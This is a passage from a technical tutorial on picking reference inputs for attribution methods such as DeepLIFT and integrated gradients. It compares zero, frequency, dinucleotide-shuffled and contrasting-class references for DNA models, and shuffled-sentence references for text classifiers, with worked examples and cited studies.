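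The all-zero reference represents a sequence of unknown letters, because sequencing software writes an unreadable letter as N, and N is commonly encoded as (0, 0, 0, 0). Ramamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) chose the all-zero reference for this reason in *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants*. They studied single-letter variants associated with Alzheimer's disease, using networks that predict how accessible DNA is to proteins in a given cell type. For selected variants, they ran DeepSHAP, a method that builds on DeepLIFT, on two copies of a 1,000-letter sequence that differed only at the variant.

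This design removes one weakness of the all-zero reference. The scores for the two copies, x₁ and x₂, add up to f(x₁) − f(r) and f(x₂) − f(r). Subtracting one total from the other cancels f(r), so the difference is unaffected even if the network's output on a thousand unknown letters is odd. How each total is divided among the letters can still depend on the reference.

*Interpretable deep learning reveals the role of an E-box motif* trains a network on 15-letter stretches of antibody genes to predict how often the middle letter mutates. It uses an all-zero reference for integrated gradients because the input is binary. This is a weak reason. Each zero is a valid binary value, but the four zeros at each position don't encode any letter, and integrated gradients passes through fractional values between the reference and the sequence anyway.

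### Inputs that are not quite DNA

None of these three references is a DNA sequence. In *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* (2020), Phuycharoen, Zarrineh and colleagues liken an all-zeros input to a black image, but add that a network trained on one-hot sequences has no well-defined prediction for it. In their tests, averaging over ten real stretches of DNA worked better.

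Like real DNA, the frequency and uniform references have four numbers at each position that add up to 1. This matters because training does not determine how a network behaves on inputs without this property. For example, a model with weights (0, 0, 2, 0) and no constant term outputs 2 for a G and 0 for any other letter. A model with weights (−1, −1, 1, −1) and a constant term of 1 gives the same outputs, so no DNA data can distinguish the two. Against an all-zeros reference, however, a G scores 2 in the first model and 1 in the second, and any other letter scores 0 in the first and −1 in the second. Against the background frequencies, both models give a G 1.6 and any other letter −0.4. This resembles the shifted digit images, where a constant term offset a change in the inputs but a zero reference made the attributions differ.

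In 2023, researchers working on genomic networks traced part of the noise in gradient maps to the average of the gradient's four components at each position. This average, μ, describes how the output would change if all four inputs rose together, which never happens in one-hot data. Training does not control μ, so it depends largely on the network's random initial weights. The researchers proposed subtracting μ from each component, which made the maps match the inserted motifs more closely in simulated DNA. On one network, the gradient pointed more than 60 degrees away from the directions that keep the sum of the four inputs fixed at roughly 5–15% of positions.

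This finding about gradients also affects the choice of reference. Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradients at a position by the differences xᵢ − rᵢ and adds the four products. Subtracting μ from every gradient component therefore changes the sum by μ times the total of the four differences. With a frequency or uniform reference, the differences add up to 1 − 1 = 0, so the noise cancels even without the subtraction. With an all-zeros reference, they add up to 1, so the score includes all of μ.

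This is a good reason to prefer frequencies to zeros, but the protection applies only to the sum at each position, so a plot of the present letter's number alone still contains the noise. It also doesn't ensure that the network behaves sensibly on fractional letters. The network trains only on the four one-hot codes, so it never sees inputs that lie between them, such as (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3).

Even a network that works as intended on real sequences can give a misleading output for fractional letters. Suppose a network counts how often the pair AA occurs. For each pair of neighbouring positions, it adds the two values for A, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to 0. In a real sequence, this gives 1 for AA and 0 for any other pair. A random background sequence of 200 letters contains about 18 AA pairs on average, because each of its 199 neighbouring pairs has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of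 being AA. At the frequency reference, every pair gives 0.3 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.4, so the count is 0. The attribution then explains the sequence's AA count relative to 0, although the researcher wanted a comparison with ordinary DNA.

Integrated gradients runs the network on more fractional letters along its path from the reference to the input. Halfway from the background frequencies to a G, the network receives (0.15, 0.1, 0.6, 0.15). NVIDIA's slides *understanding genome regulation with interpretable deep learning* say that a straight path to one-hot DNA can produce chaotic behaviour, and suggest this as a possible reason why integrated gradients sometimes does worse than gradient × input on DNA. DeepLIFT doesn't use a path, but it still runs the network on the reference.

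*Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements* uses background frequencies without giving the network fractional inputs. Its method starts from a background distribution of letters and gradually shifts the probabilities until the sequence being explained is almost certain. At each step, it draws a batch of complete sequences from the current probabilities, runs the network on them, and averages the gradients. Every input is therefore proper one-hot DNA, but the method needs many more runs, and sampling adds some randomness to the scores.

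Users who stay with the simple frequency vector can test whether it represents the background by drawing a few hundred random sequences with the same letter frequencies, averaging the network's outputs on them, and comparing the result with f(r). In the AA example, the average would be about 18 and f(r) about 0. A gap that large means that the frequency vector represents the sequences poorly and that the sequences themselves would make better references.

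## DNA: shuffled copies and real sequences as references

Using a complete DNA sequence as the reference avoids the problem of fractional letters. Researchers usually make one by shuffling the letters of the sequence they are explaining, but some use real sequences from a group they want to compare it with.

### The dinucleotide shuffle by hand

A plain shuffle puts the letters in random order and preserves only the number of times each letter occurs. The dinucleotide shuffle also preserves the number of times each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. Jiang, Anderson and colleagues (2008), in *uShuffle*, explain the algorithm, which treats the sequence as a route along arrows and looks for another route along the same arrows. For AGATAAG, which contains the GATA1 word GATAA, it works like this:

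1. Make a node for each different letter. Here the nodes are A, G and T.
2. Draw an arrow for each pair of neighbouring letters. The pairs are AG, GA, AT, TA, AA and AG, so there are two arrows from A to G and one each from G to A, from A to T, from T to A, and from A back to itself.
3. Start at the first letter of the sequence and follow the arrows in random order, using every arrow exactly once.
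4. Write down the letters along the way.

Mathematicians call such a route an Eulerian walk. Each arrow stands for one pair, so the new sequence has the same pairs as the old one.

A careless walk can get stuck. The route A → G → A → G uses up the only arrow out of G while three other arrows remain. To prevent this, the algorithm chooses the last exit from each letter in advance, so that the last exits always lead towards the final letter of the sequence. In AGATAAG, T has only one exit, to A, and the last exit from A must lead to G. The other exits from A go to G, T and A itself, and the walk can take these in any order. That gives 3! = 6 sequences:

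| Order of exits from A | Sequence |
|---|---|
| G, T, A, then G | AGATAAG (the original) |
| G, A, T, then G | AGAATAG |
| T, G, A, then G | ATAGAAG |
| T, A, G, then G | ATAAGAG |
| A, G, T, then G | AAGATAG |
| A, T, G, then G | AATAGAG |

Four As, two Gs and one T can be arranged in 105 different orders. Six of these keep the same adjacent pairs, and the other 99 change them. Of the six, only the original contains GATAA. A sequence of several hundred letters normally has so many pair-preserving orders that the shuffle almost never returns the original.

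The first and last letters stay where they are, so those two positions always score zero. The shuffling algorithm should give every permissible order the same probability, because otherwise some orders would count for more in an average. According to Jiang and colleagues, the earliest version, by Fitch, did not, and Altschul and Erickson published the first that did.

### Why pairs, and why not longer words

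Natural DNA uses some pairs much more than others, and a network trained on it may react when a reference breaks the pattern. For example, the pair CG, to which cells attach chemical tags called methyl groups, is rare in the DNA of mammals. A plain shuffle of 200 letters that include 40 Cs and 40 Gs creates 8 CG pairs on average, even if the original has only one. The scores would then partly reflect the extra CG pairs that the shuffle introduced. *Tutorial A3*, in the documentation of tangermeme, a software library for analysing DNA models, gives methylation as a reason for keeping the pairs when shuffling.

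The same algorithm can preserve triplets or longer words, but preserving longer words leaves more of each motif intact. If a shuffle preserved all seven-letter words, every copy would still contain AGATAAG. Even triplets are restrictive, since AGATAAG on its own can't be rearranged while keeping the same triplets and the same first and last pair. Preserving pairs is a compromise that keeps the local composition and still breaks up most motifs.

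Shuffling suits regulatory DNA because its meaning depends on the arrangement of letters. A protein that binds AGATAAG does not bind the same seven letters in just any order, and a single A means nothing by itself. Many words, by contrast, keep much of their meaning anywhere in a sentence. Shuffling the DNA removes the motif but keeps the composition. With this reference, the answer to Shrikumar and colleagues' guiding question is "DNA with the same letters and pairs, but without this arrangement".

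tangermeme recommends a biologically plausible reference for which the network does not predict the activity under study. A shuffled copy is plausible only up to a point, because it loses every pattern longer than a pair, including patterns that have nothing to do with motifs. It is still much closer to real DNA than a vector of zeros.

### Averaging over many shuffles

A single shuffled copy often has the same letter as the original at some positions, and those positions score zero. If A and T each make up 30% of the letters and C and G each make up 20%, an average of 5 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.9 letters in the motif AGATAAG match by chance, so about two of its seven letters would appear not to matter.

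A copy can also contain the motif by chance. If each letter is independent, the probability that seven given positions read AGATAAG is

0.3⁵ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0001

A sequence of 200 letters has 194 possible starting positions, so the expected number of occurrences is about 0.02, or one in every 50 sequences. The shorter word GATAA has an expected count of about 0.3, so more than a quarter of references contain it. These figures are approximate for shuffled copies because their letters are not quite independent.

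Suppose a model counts copies of AGATAAG, and the explained sequence has one. If the only reference also has one, at a different place, the output is 1 for both, so the scores add up to 0. The real motif gets a total of 1, and the place where the reference has its copy gets −1. A reader would take the −1 as evidence against activity in a stretch of DNA that does nothing. If the user averages over 20 references and only one of them contains the motif, the false −1 shrinks to −0.05.

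tangermeme illustrates this with two identical copies of a motif called AP-1 in a sequence of 2,000 letters. With one shuffled reference, several letters in one of the copies score zero. The scores of the two copies become more alike as the number of shuffles rises from 1 to 50, and each additional shuffle makes less difference. The tutorial recommends more references for longer sequences. The arithmetic supports this, since 2,114 letters, the input length of one widely used network, would contain AGATAAG about 0.2 times by chance, ten times as often as 200 letters.

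Whether scores add up to f(x) − f(r) should be checked for each pair of input and reference before averaging, because averaging makes software errors harder to spot. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* gives an example with 20 shuffled references and a network that predicts binding of the protein GATA2. Two software packages produced identical scores, but the built-in check in one of them, Captum, reported gaps of 2.3 to 3.8. This was a false alarm, because Captum ran the check after converting DeepLIFT's multipliers into scores for DNA. For another output of the network, gaps of 0.7 to 1.4 were real, because the software had treated a non-linear operation as linear.

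A user comparing scores for two outputs of one network should also use the same shuffled copies for both. Otherwise, some of the difference between the scores comes from the random shuffling.

### A benchmark with implanted motifs

Prakash and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of references for DNA. They wanted simulated data that resembled the genome more closely than Shrikumar and colleagues' random backgrounds with two motifs. They took the central 400 letters from real stretches of DNA that are accessible to proteins in one of five human cell types, and searched them for motifs. Then they shuffled each sequence, keeping its pairs of adjacent letters, and put the motifs back in their original positions.

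The negative examples came from DNA that is accessible in other cell types but not in the one being studied. Their motifs also stayed in place, but the background around them came from a shuffled copy of a randomly chosen positive sequence. Therefore, a network could not separate the two classes by composition and had to learn which motifs occur together and where.

For each cell type, they adapted two published networks, DeepSEA Beluga and Basset, to the simulated data. They computed scores for the 10,000 training sequences that the DeepSEA network most confidently classified as positive. They then sorted the positions in each sequence by absolute score and measured how consistently positions inside motifs ranked above the others.

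DeepLIFT consistently recovered the motifs better with shuffled references than with the all-zero reference or the letter frequencies. More shuffles improved the results, but the gains tapered off after 20. The reference also mattered more than the choice between DeepLIFT's two rules, Rescale and RevealCancel, which performed about equally well.

This result calls for caution because the simulated backgrounds are themselves dinucleotide shuffles. Shuffling one of these sequences again produces almost exactly the kind of background that surrounds its motifs, so the benchmark favours shuffled references, just as the earlier simulation, with its independently drawn letters, favoured the frequency reference. Since composition can't distinguish the two classes, the networks were also unlikely to learn anything that a shuffled reference would hide.

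The benchmark is good evidence that shuffled references help to find motifs when composition carries no information, but it does not show how large the advantage is on real DNA. A fairer simulation would implant the motifs in real, inactive DNA, although that DNA could contain unknown motifs. Prakash and colleagues shuffled the sequences to avoid this problem.

### Halfway between two sequences

A shuffled reference is a valid DNA sequence, but the straight path that integrated gradients follows from it to the input still passes through fractional letters, such as half an A and half a T.

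The earlier AA counter, which adds the two A values of each neighbouring pair and keeps only the excess over 1, shows how this can affect the output. AATT and TTAA each contain one AA, so the output is 1 for both. At a fraction α of the way from one to the other, the output is |1 − 2α|, which falls to 0 at the midpoint and rises back to 1. The scores are still sensible here, with ½ for each A in the sequence and −½ for each position where only the reference has an A. This is because the counter handles fractions in a simple way, which a trained network may not do.

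Prakash and colleagues plotted a trained network's logits along the lines between sequences and their shuffled copies. The logits did not change smoothly from one value to the other, and at some points moved further from the value for the actual sequence. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this is why integrated gradients sometimes recovered motifs less well than gradient × input, which uses no path. The plots are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Using too few points along the line is unlikely to be the cause, since 10 and 20 points gave nearly identical results.

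DeepLIFT doesn't follow a path from the reference to the input, so with a shuffled copy as the reference, it runs the network only on valid DNA sequences. One weakness is that it can give different scores for two networks that compute exactly the same function but are wired differently.

### What shuffling hides

A shuffled copy has the same composition as the original, so comparing the two cannot show how much a model relies on composition. Suppose a model adds 2 to its output for every G, and a sequence of 200 letters has 80 Gs, twice as many as the background in the earlier simulation. The output is 160 for the sequence and for every shuffled copy, so the scores add up to 0, with each G scoring about 1.2 and every other letter about −0.8. With the background frequencies as the reference, the scores add up to 80, which is the effect of the 40 extra Gs.

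Dinucleotide shuffling likewise hides the effect of dinucleotide counts, because it preserves them. A model that only counts AA gives the same output for a sequence and all its shuffled copies, even if the sequence has an unusual AA count.

Real networks may well learn composition. Prakash and colleagues balanced the backgrounds of their two classes because differences in the share of Gs and Cs can confuse the interpretation of networks trained on real data. Running a network on the shuffled copies is an easy way to test whether it relies on composition. If the average output stays close to the output for the original, the network is responding mainly to something the shuffle preserves, and the attribution scores explain only the small difference between the two outputs. A second set of references, such as random stretches of the genome, can then show what the composition contributes.

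Shuffling can also fail on repetitive DNA. No other order of ATATATAT has the same adjacent pairs and the same first and last letters, so the reference equals the input and every score is zero. A longer sequence that contains such a repeat can be shuffled in more ways, but this case is a reason to check a few of the shuffled copies before using them.

It is sometimes useful to shuffle only part of the sequence. tangermeme shuffles just 25 positions around one of the two AP-1 motifs. The scores then describe what the arrangement of bases in that window adds to the unchanged sequence around it. All positions outside the window score zero, regardless of their importance.

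### References from a contrasting class

Many questions in biology concern the difference between two groups, and a shuffled copy belongs to neither. In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) took their references from the comparison group.

Jha and colleagues studied RNA splicing, the process in which a cell cuts some stretches out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins the remaining ones, the exons. Some exons end up in the finished RNA in one tissue but not in another, while constitutive exons are always included. The researchers wanted to know which features distinguish exons with brain-specific splicing from constitutive ones, so they used constitutive exons as references.

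Their network took as input a list of 1,357 features of three neighbouring exons and the DNA around them, rather than the DNA letters themselves. The features included known motifs, the frequencies of short sequences, and how well conserved each region is. A reference of all zeros makes little sense for such a list, since no exon has a length of 0.

They compared four ways to choose references from the constitutive exons:

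- pick exons at random
- sort the exons into clusters and use the centre of each cluster
- use the exons closest to the median of the group
- use the exons most similar to the explained one, leaving out the very closest in case it is an outlier

They also tried a reference that needs no contrasting class. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it, to decode a code of all zeros. The result was something like the average exon.

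Besides the straight line, they tested three paths meant to stay closer to real data. One is a straight line through the autoencoder's compressed codes, with each point then decoded. The other two step between similar training examples, with similarity measured on the original features in one and on the codes in the other.

Finally, they grouped closely related features, which left 781 groups, and tested which groups had larger absolute scores in the brain-specific exons than in a random set of exons. The table gives the number of groups that passed.

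| Reference | Path | Significant groups |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Straight line | 0 |
| All zeros | Three other paths | 24, 85 and 488 |
| Decoded average exon | Straight line | 73 |
| Decoded average exon | Three other paths | 354 to 534 |
| Constitutive exons near the median | Straight line | 621 |

With the constitutive exons near the median as the reference, all four paths gave similar numbers of groups. A reference that fits the question apparently made the choice of path less important.

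Jha and colleagues acknowledge that more groups do not necessarily mean a better explanation, and 621 is about 80% of all the groups. They therefore checked whether the highest-scoring groups included known biological features, and the median reference did well. But they had defined the known features by testing which ones differ in frequency between brain-specific and constitutive exons. So the reference and the test use the same contrast, much as the reference and the background do in the DNA benchmark.

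They also retrained networks on only the significant groups. About 70 to 100 groups were enough for the best predictions, and the networks predicted equally well with the groups from nearly every combination that found at least that many. This is evidence against the all-zero reference with a straight line, which found no significant groups, but it does not show that finding 621 groups is better than finding 85.

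Their work on the liver offers more independent evidence. Using both the decoded average exon and the median constitutive exons as references, they found a significant group of features that matched the motif of a protein called A1CF. Another team's data then showed that many exons with liver-specific splicing change when mice lack the A1CF gene, and that the protein binds near them. These data confirmed the regulator found through the attributions, but they don't show which reference is best.

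The same approach works for other data in which each input number has a fixed meaning, such as gene activity. *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models* explains why a network classifies a sample as a tumour by comparing that sample with a median sample of normal tissue.

Raw DNA is harder because position 57 in one sequence has no relation to position 57 in another. A median taken position by position would combine unrelated letters, and two sequences with the same motif can look completely different if one is shifted by a single letter. The remaining option is to choose real sequences at random, like the ten that Phuycharoen and colleagues averaged over. Real sequences also contain motifs, which appear as negative scores at arbitrary positions, so they probably need more averaging than shuffled copies. But using them can reveal differences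 in composition that shuffling removes.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Dinucleotide shuffles are now the default for networks that read single letters. tangermeme makes 20 shuffled copies unless the user asks for something else, and the tutorial from SHAP makes 100 for each explained sequence. Recent studies use similar numbers:

- *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (2026) uses 20 shuffled copies per sequence, to disrupt the motifs and keep the pair composition.
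- *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* (2025) uses 100, and also averages the scores over several trained copies of the model.
- *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* (2026) uses 10, with a version of integrated gradients that samples from several references.

The plant model's inputs also contain masked stretches, in which every letter is an N. The researchers shuffled only the readable fragments and copied the masked ones unchanged, so each reference had the same gaps as the real input and the gaps automatically scored zero.

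In *UniChrom*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use two kinds of reference for a single model that predicts whether two distant stretches of DNA touch in the cell. They use shuffled copies for the DNA letters, and 2,000 random training examples for the model's other inputs, which are measurements of chemical marks and bound proteins. This division is sensible because shuffling measurements of different things would put values where they have no meaning.

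None of these studies set out to test whether shuffling was the best choice, so their agreement is better evidence that shuffling is common practice than that it works well. tangermeme's developer doubts that anyone knows the best reference, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate one, and considers all-zero and uniform references reasonable in some cases.

### Genome language models

Genome language models learn from large amounts of unlabelled DNA before researchers train them for a specific task. Many are transformers, the type of network behind text models such as ChatGPT. Using a different type of network does not in itself require a new reference. *ETNet* (2025), a transformer that predicts contacts between enhancers, also uses dinucleotide-shuffled references to score individual letters.

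How a model splits up the DNA can change the procedure. Some genome language models read tokens of several letters, and these tokens can overlap. In *Decoding promoter activity from DNA sequence using pre-trained language models* (2026), each token is six letters long, so AGATAAG becomes AGATAA followed by GATAAG. If only the second token is replaced with CCCCCC, the sequence's second letter is G in the first token but C in the second, so no DNA sequence could produce these tokens. Shuffling overlapping tokens causes the same kind of contradiction. Shuffling the letters before splitting them into tokens avoids it.

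The promoter study uses SHAP rather than LIME, another explanation method, partly because changing one overlapping token disturbs the context of its neighbours. But any version of SHAP that switches tokens separately has the same problem. The study's references are random DNA sequences of the same length as the promoter being explained. Unlike shuffled copies, they do not keep the promoter's mix of letters, so a token can score highly simply because the promoter is rich in certain letters.

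Other models use tokens that do not overlap, including DNABERT-2, whose tokens vary in length. *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae* (2026) used DNABERT-2 to predict where yeast begins to copy its DNA. Token-shuffling tests and an analysis of the model's attention suggested that its predictions depend strongly on which tokens are present. Shuffled tokens would be a poor reference for this model, because shuffling leaves every informative token intact.

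Shuffling the letters does break up these tokens, but the new sequence may split at different places and into a different number of tokens, so the input's tokens no longer have counterparts in the reference. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients need such counterparts to subtract one input from the other. One solution is to treat fixed blocks of letters as the parts and estimate Shapley values for them, building each hybrid as a complete DNA sequence before splitting it into tokens. This needs many more runs of the model, but the question stays the same as for a network that reads single letters.

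## Text: what a shuffled sentence measures

The DNA recipe is easy to apply to text. The user shuffles the words of a sentence, uses the result as the reference, and averages the scores over many shuffles. Two models small enough to work through by hand show what those scores mean.

### A model that adds up word weights

A sentiment model rates how favourable a text is. Suppose one adds a fixed weight for each word, and the words of "the film was very good" have weights 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4. The model outputs 5. Every shuffle contains the same five words, so the model outputs 5 for it too, and the scores must add up to 5 − 5 = 0.

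The individual scores need not be zero. At each position, the attribution method compares the actual word with the word that the shuffle put there, so a word's score is its own weight minus the other word's weight. In the shuffle "good the was film very", the word "good" takes the place of "the", which therefore scores 0 − 4 = −4. Across all 5! = 120 orders, each of the five words lands in each position 24 times. The average score of word i is therefore

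score = wᵢ − w̄

where wᵢ is the word's weight and w̄ is the mean weight of the sentence, here 5/5 = 1.

| Word | Weight | Against "good the was film very" | Average over all shuffles | Against a neutral filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| film | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| was | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| very | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| good | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The word "very" adds 1 to the output but scores 0, because its weight equals the mean. The three neutral words score −1 each, so a reader would think "the" counts against the film. In the last column, the words are replaced with a filler whose output is 0, so the scores equal the weights.

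The mean differs between texts, so a word's score depends on the words around it. "Good" always has a weight of 4, but it scores 0 in the one-word review "good", 2 in "good film", and 3.96 in a 100-word review whose other words are all neutral. Scores are distorted only slightly in long texts with few loaded words. Words within a text also still rank correctly from highest to lowest, since each loses the same amount. But if every word is equally favourable, as in "brilliant, moving, funny" with a weight of 4 each, all the scores are zero.

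Some real classifiers ignore word order. Gholizadeh and Zhou (2021), in *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, sorted Yelp reviews into good and bad with a model that first averages the vectors representing a review's words. Shuffling the words doesn't change the average, so it doesn't change the model's output. The model still reached an F1 score of 84% on 20,000 new reviews (F1 combines the share of bad reviews found with the share of reviews labeled bad that were bad). With shuffled references, the attribution scores for each review would add up to zero, however confident the model was.

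Gholizadeh and Zhou also averaged each word's scores over many reviews to rank the vocabulary, and "pathetic" and "lackluster" were near the top for bad reviews. They did not use shuffled references. If they had, a harsh word that mostly appears among other harsh words would have ranked too low.

### What word order adds

Most modern models also respond to how words combine. Take the text "not good film" and a model that adds 3 for "good", subtracts 5 if "not" stands directly before "good", and ignores "film". The output is 3 − 5 = −2. Three words have six possible orders:

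| Order | Output |
|---|---|
| not good film (the original) | −2 |
| film not good | −2 |
| not film good | 3 |
| good not film | 3 |
| good film not | 3 |
| film good not | 3 |

The average output is (2 × (−2) + 4 × 3)/6 = 4/3, so the scores add up to −2 − 4/3 = −10/3. The 3 points for "good" are present in every order, so they cancel, leaving the −5 for the pair in the original minus its average of −5/3 over the shuffles. The total therefore measures only the effect of word order and would be the same if "good" had a weight of 30.

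The total falls short of the full −5 because some shuffles contain "not good" by chance. In a text of n different words, a random shuffle keeps a given pair of neighbouring words together and in order with probability 1/n, so the total captures two-thirds of the pair's effect here and 95% in a text of 20 words. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) uses shuffles to test how sensitive models are to word order, and avoids this problem by reshuffling until no original pair is left. For "not good film", that leaves three orders, all with an output of 3, and the total becomes −5.

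The individual scores are harder to interpret than the total. In the Shapley calculation with "good not film" as the reference, switching the first position gives "not not film", with an output of 0, and switching the second gives "good good film", with an output of 6. Averaged over both switching orders, "not" scores −5.5 and "good" scores 0.5. Averaging these scores over all six references gives about −3.08 for "not", 0.33 for "good" and −0.58 for "film".

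The model ignores "film", so its score should be 0. It gets −0.58 because "good" is in its position in two of the six references, and replacing it with "film" removes "good". With a neutral filler as the reference, which gives an output of 0, the Shapley values are −2.5, 0.5 and 0. So even a user who wants to know about word order should rely on the total and be wary of the scores of single words.

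### The reaction to broken grammar

Shuffled text is also rarely grammatical, and a model may react to that. Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, observe that almost all reorderings of a sentence are out of distribution in most natural languages. The model's response to such text becomes part of f(x) − f(r).

Suppose the model that adds up word weights also subtracts 2 from any ungrammatical text. "Good the was film very" then gets 5 − 2 = 3, so the scores for the original sentence add up to 5 − 3 = 2. These 2 points come only from the reference being ungrammatical, but a reader would take them as evidence that the model found something favourable in the sentence. A trained model could just as well add points for ungrammatical text, or respond differently to each shuffle.

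Making the reference grammatical would not stop the words from cancelling. "Was the film very good" is a correct question made of the same five words, so broken grammar can't affect the model's output, but the weights still cancel and the scores add up to zero. A reference made of random words from other reviews doesn't cancel the weights, but it is still ungrammatical. A shuffled sentence has both faults. The cancellation is usually more serious, because it removes what most users want to know and would remain even if a model handled scrambled text perfectly.

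### Why DNA is different

Shuffling a DNA sequence destroys its motifs, so the prediction is usually low, as tangermeme recommends for a reference. But shuffling a review leaves the prediction exactly as favourable as before, at least in the additive model.

The difference lies in the size of the meaningful unit. Shrikumar's slides, published by NVIDIA, describe regulatory proteins as binding to "DNA words", so the counterpart of a word is a motif of several letters. Shuffling the letters of DNA breaks up the motif, whereas shuffling the words of a sentence leaves "good" intact. A DNA shuffle equivalent to a word shuffle would have to move each motif whole, which would leave most of the evidence for binding in place.

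Shuffling the letters of a text would be closer to the DNA method. It might turn "good" into "odog", which removes the word. But a language model would split that string into fragments that rarely appear together in its training data, so its response to strange text would probably account for even more of the scores.

DNA and text differ here only in degree. The share of Gs and Cs can affect a DNA network's output wherever the letters stand, and word order determines who bit whom in "the dog bit the man". But for most questions about a text's topic or tone, the words provide much of the answer whatever their order.

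The rule of preserving neighbouring pairs in DNA doesn't transfer to text either. DNA has only four letters, so they recur often and a long sequence can be rearranged in many ways that keep the same pairs. In "the film was very good", no word recurs, so only the original order keeps the same pairs. The reference is then identical to the input, and every score is zero. Repeated words allow a little freedom, but the only other order of "the dog saw the cat near the house" with the same pairs is "the cat near the dog saw the house", which is also grammatical. In practice, a shuffled-text reference has to use a plain shuffle.

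### Positions and pieces of words

For text, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT subtract embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent tokens. Gholizadeh and Zhou point out that the same position may hold unrelated content in different texts. This is also true of raw DNA.

When the reference is a shuffled sentence, "good" is compared with "film" in one shuffle and with "very" in the next. Averaging over shuffles evens out these chance differences, as it does for DNA, but each word is still being compared with the other words in its own sentence.

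Most language models complicate this further by splitting rarer words into pieces. For example, "unforgettable" might become the three tokens "un", "forget" and "table". Shuffling the tokens scatters these pieces, so the reference may contain a stray "forget" unrelated to the original text.

Shuffling whole words keeps each word's pieces together but misaligns everything else. If the explained text is "the film was unforgettable" and the reference is "unforgettable the film was", the method compares "the" with "un" and "film" with "forget". It therefore scores each word against a fragment that means little on its own.

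With any reference, the user also has to combine the scores of a word's pieces into one score. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two ways to do this. The user can average the scores, or take the one with the largest absolute value and keep its sign. Averaging can dilute a word's score when one piece has the opposite sign. Neither method preserves summation-to-delta, which requires adding the scores.

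### When word order is the question

Shuffling is a sensible choice when the user wants to know what word order contributes. It fits the advice to keep what one doesn't care about and scramble what one does, because the words stay and only their order changes. A shuffled copy is close to ideal as a reference for a model that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It has the same words without the grammar, so the output should be low, and the user wants to measure the effect of broken grammar on that output.

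A shuffled reference can also split the total measured against another reference into two parts, the effect of the words themselves and the effect of their order. For "not good film", the model outputs 0 on a neutral filler, an average of 4/3 on the shuffles and −2 on the original. The words therefore contribute 4/3 and their order contributes −10/3, which add up to the total of −2 measured against the filler. The split is slightly inexact because some shuffles contain "not good" by chance, so the 4/3 includes some of the effect of order.

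Lu and Datta built a method around this idea. It treats a text of n words as 2n parts, one for each word's identity and one for each word's position. It switches off a word by replacing it with another word or a mask token, and switches off positions by shuffling the words that occupy them. The method then computes a Shapley value for each part.

Lu and Datta applied it to models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctors visited the lawyers" does not imply "the lawyers visited the doctors", although the words are the same. A BERT model (an early transformer for text) often wrongly classified such pairs as "follows", so they compared it with two retrained versions, one trained on sentences with their parts inverted and the other on examples that a model with no access to word order could not learn. In the table, a positive score indicates a push towards "follows".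 Scores are averaged over cases where the correct answer is "does not follow". HANS is a set of sentence pairs that share words but often differ in meaning.

| Model | Score of the words | Score of the order | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on identical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.01 | −0.60 | 58% | 100% |
| Retrained on inverted sentences | 0.36 | −0.58 | 67% | 64% |
| Retrained on harder examples | 0.37 | −0.69 | 72% | 94% |

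Training on inverted sentences improved accuracy on HANS but barely changed the order score. The model had apparently become less likely to accept any pair of sentences with the same words. Lu and Datta checked this with pairs of identical sentences, where the second always follows from the first, and the model got only 64% of them right. Ordinary Shapley values, which score only the words, made the two retrained models look the same.

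In sentiment models, the position of "not" mattered a lot in "not bad" but less in "not good". Lu and Datta suggest that "not" is itself a negative word, so a model can rate "not good" correctly without linking "not" to "good". They tested this by adding phrases such as "not gonna lie" to the end of simple favourable sentences like "The movie is good". Accuracy fell to 85% for both BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but stayed at 100% for two models with larger order scores. With a comma before the added phrase, accuracy was 99% for BERT and 96% for DistilBERT. Shuffling helped to find this weakness, which would not have been visible from the words alone.

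A shuffled sentence is less useful for finding which part of the word order matters. Lu and Datta consider an extreme model that gives the same output to every reordered sentence. All n positions then get equal scores, because moving any word loses the effect. A grammar checker that rejects every scrambled sentence would behave much like this. Shuffling only a few neighbouring words, as tangermeme does with a short window of DNA, tests the order in just that part of the sentence.

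Users may also want to separate the effect of one phrase from the model's general response to scrambled text. *Compared to What?* (2026), on measuring how prompt changes affect a language model, likens choosing a reference distribution to choosing an experiment's control condition. For the phrase "not good", a suitable control is a second scrambled text that differs only in lacking this phrase. "Film not good" scores −2 and "film good not" scores 3, so the difference is −5. If bad grammar lowers both scores equally, its effect cancels out in the difference.

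### Tests and recommendations

No published study appears to have compared shuffled copies of ordinary sentences with other references, though two experiments come fairly close. The case against using shuffled copies to explain words therefore rests on the arithmetic above and on indirect evidence.

Lu and Datta ran one of them on artificial sequences of eight symbols. They trained transformers to recognise sequences with certain repetitions, such as two equal symbols at the start, so they knew which symbols and positions should score highly. For integrated gradients, they used zero vectors as the reference for the symbols. For the positions, they tried both a zero vector and a random reassignment of the positions, which they describe as equivalent to shuffling the sequence.

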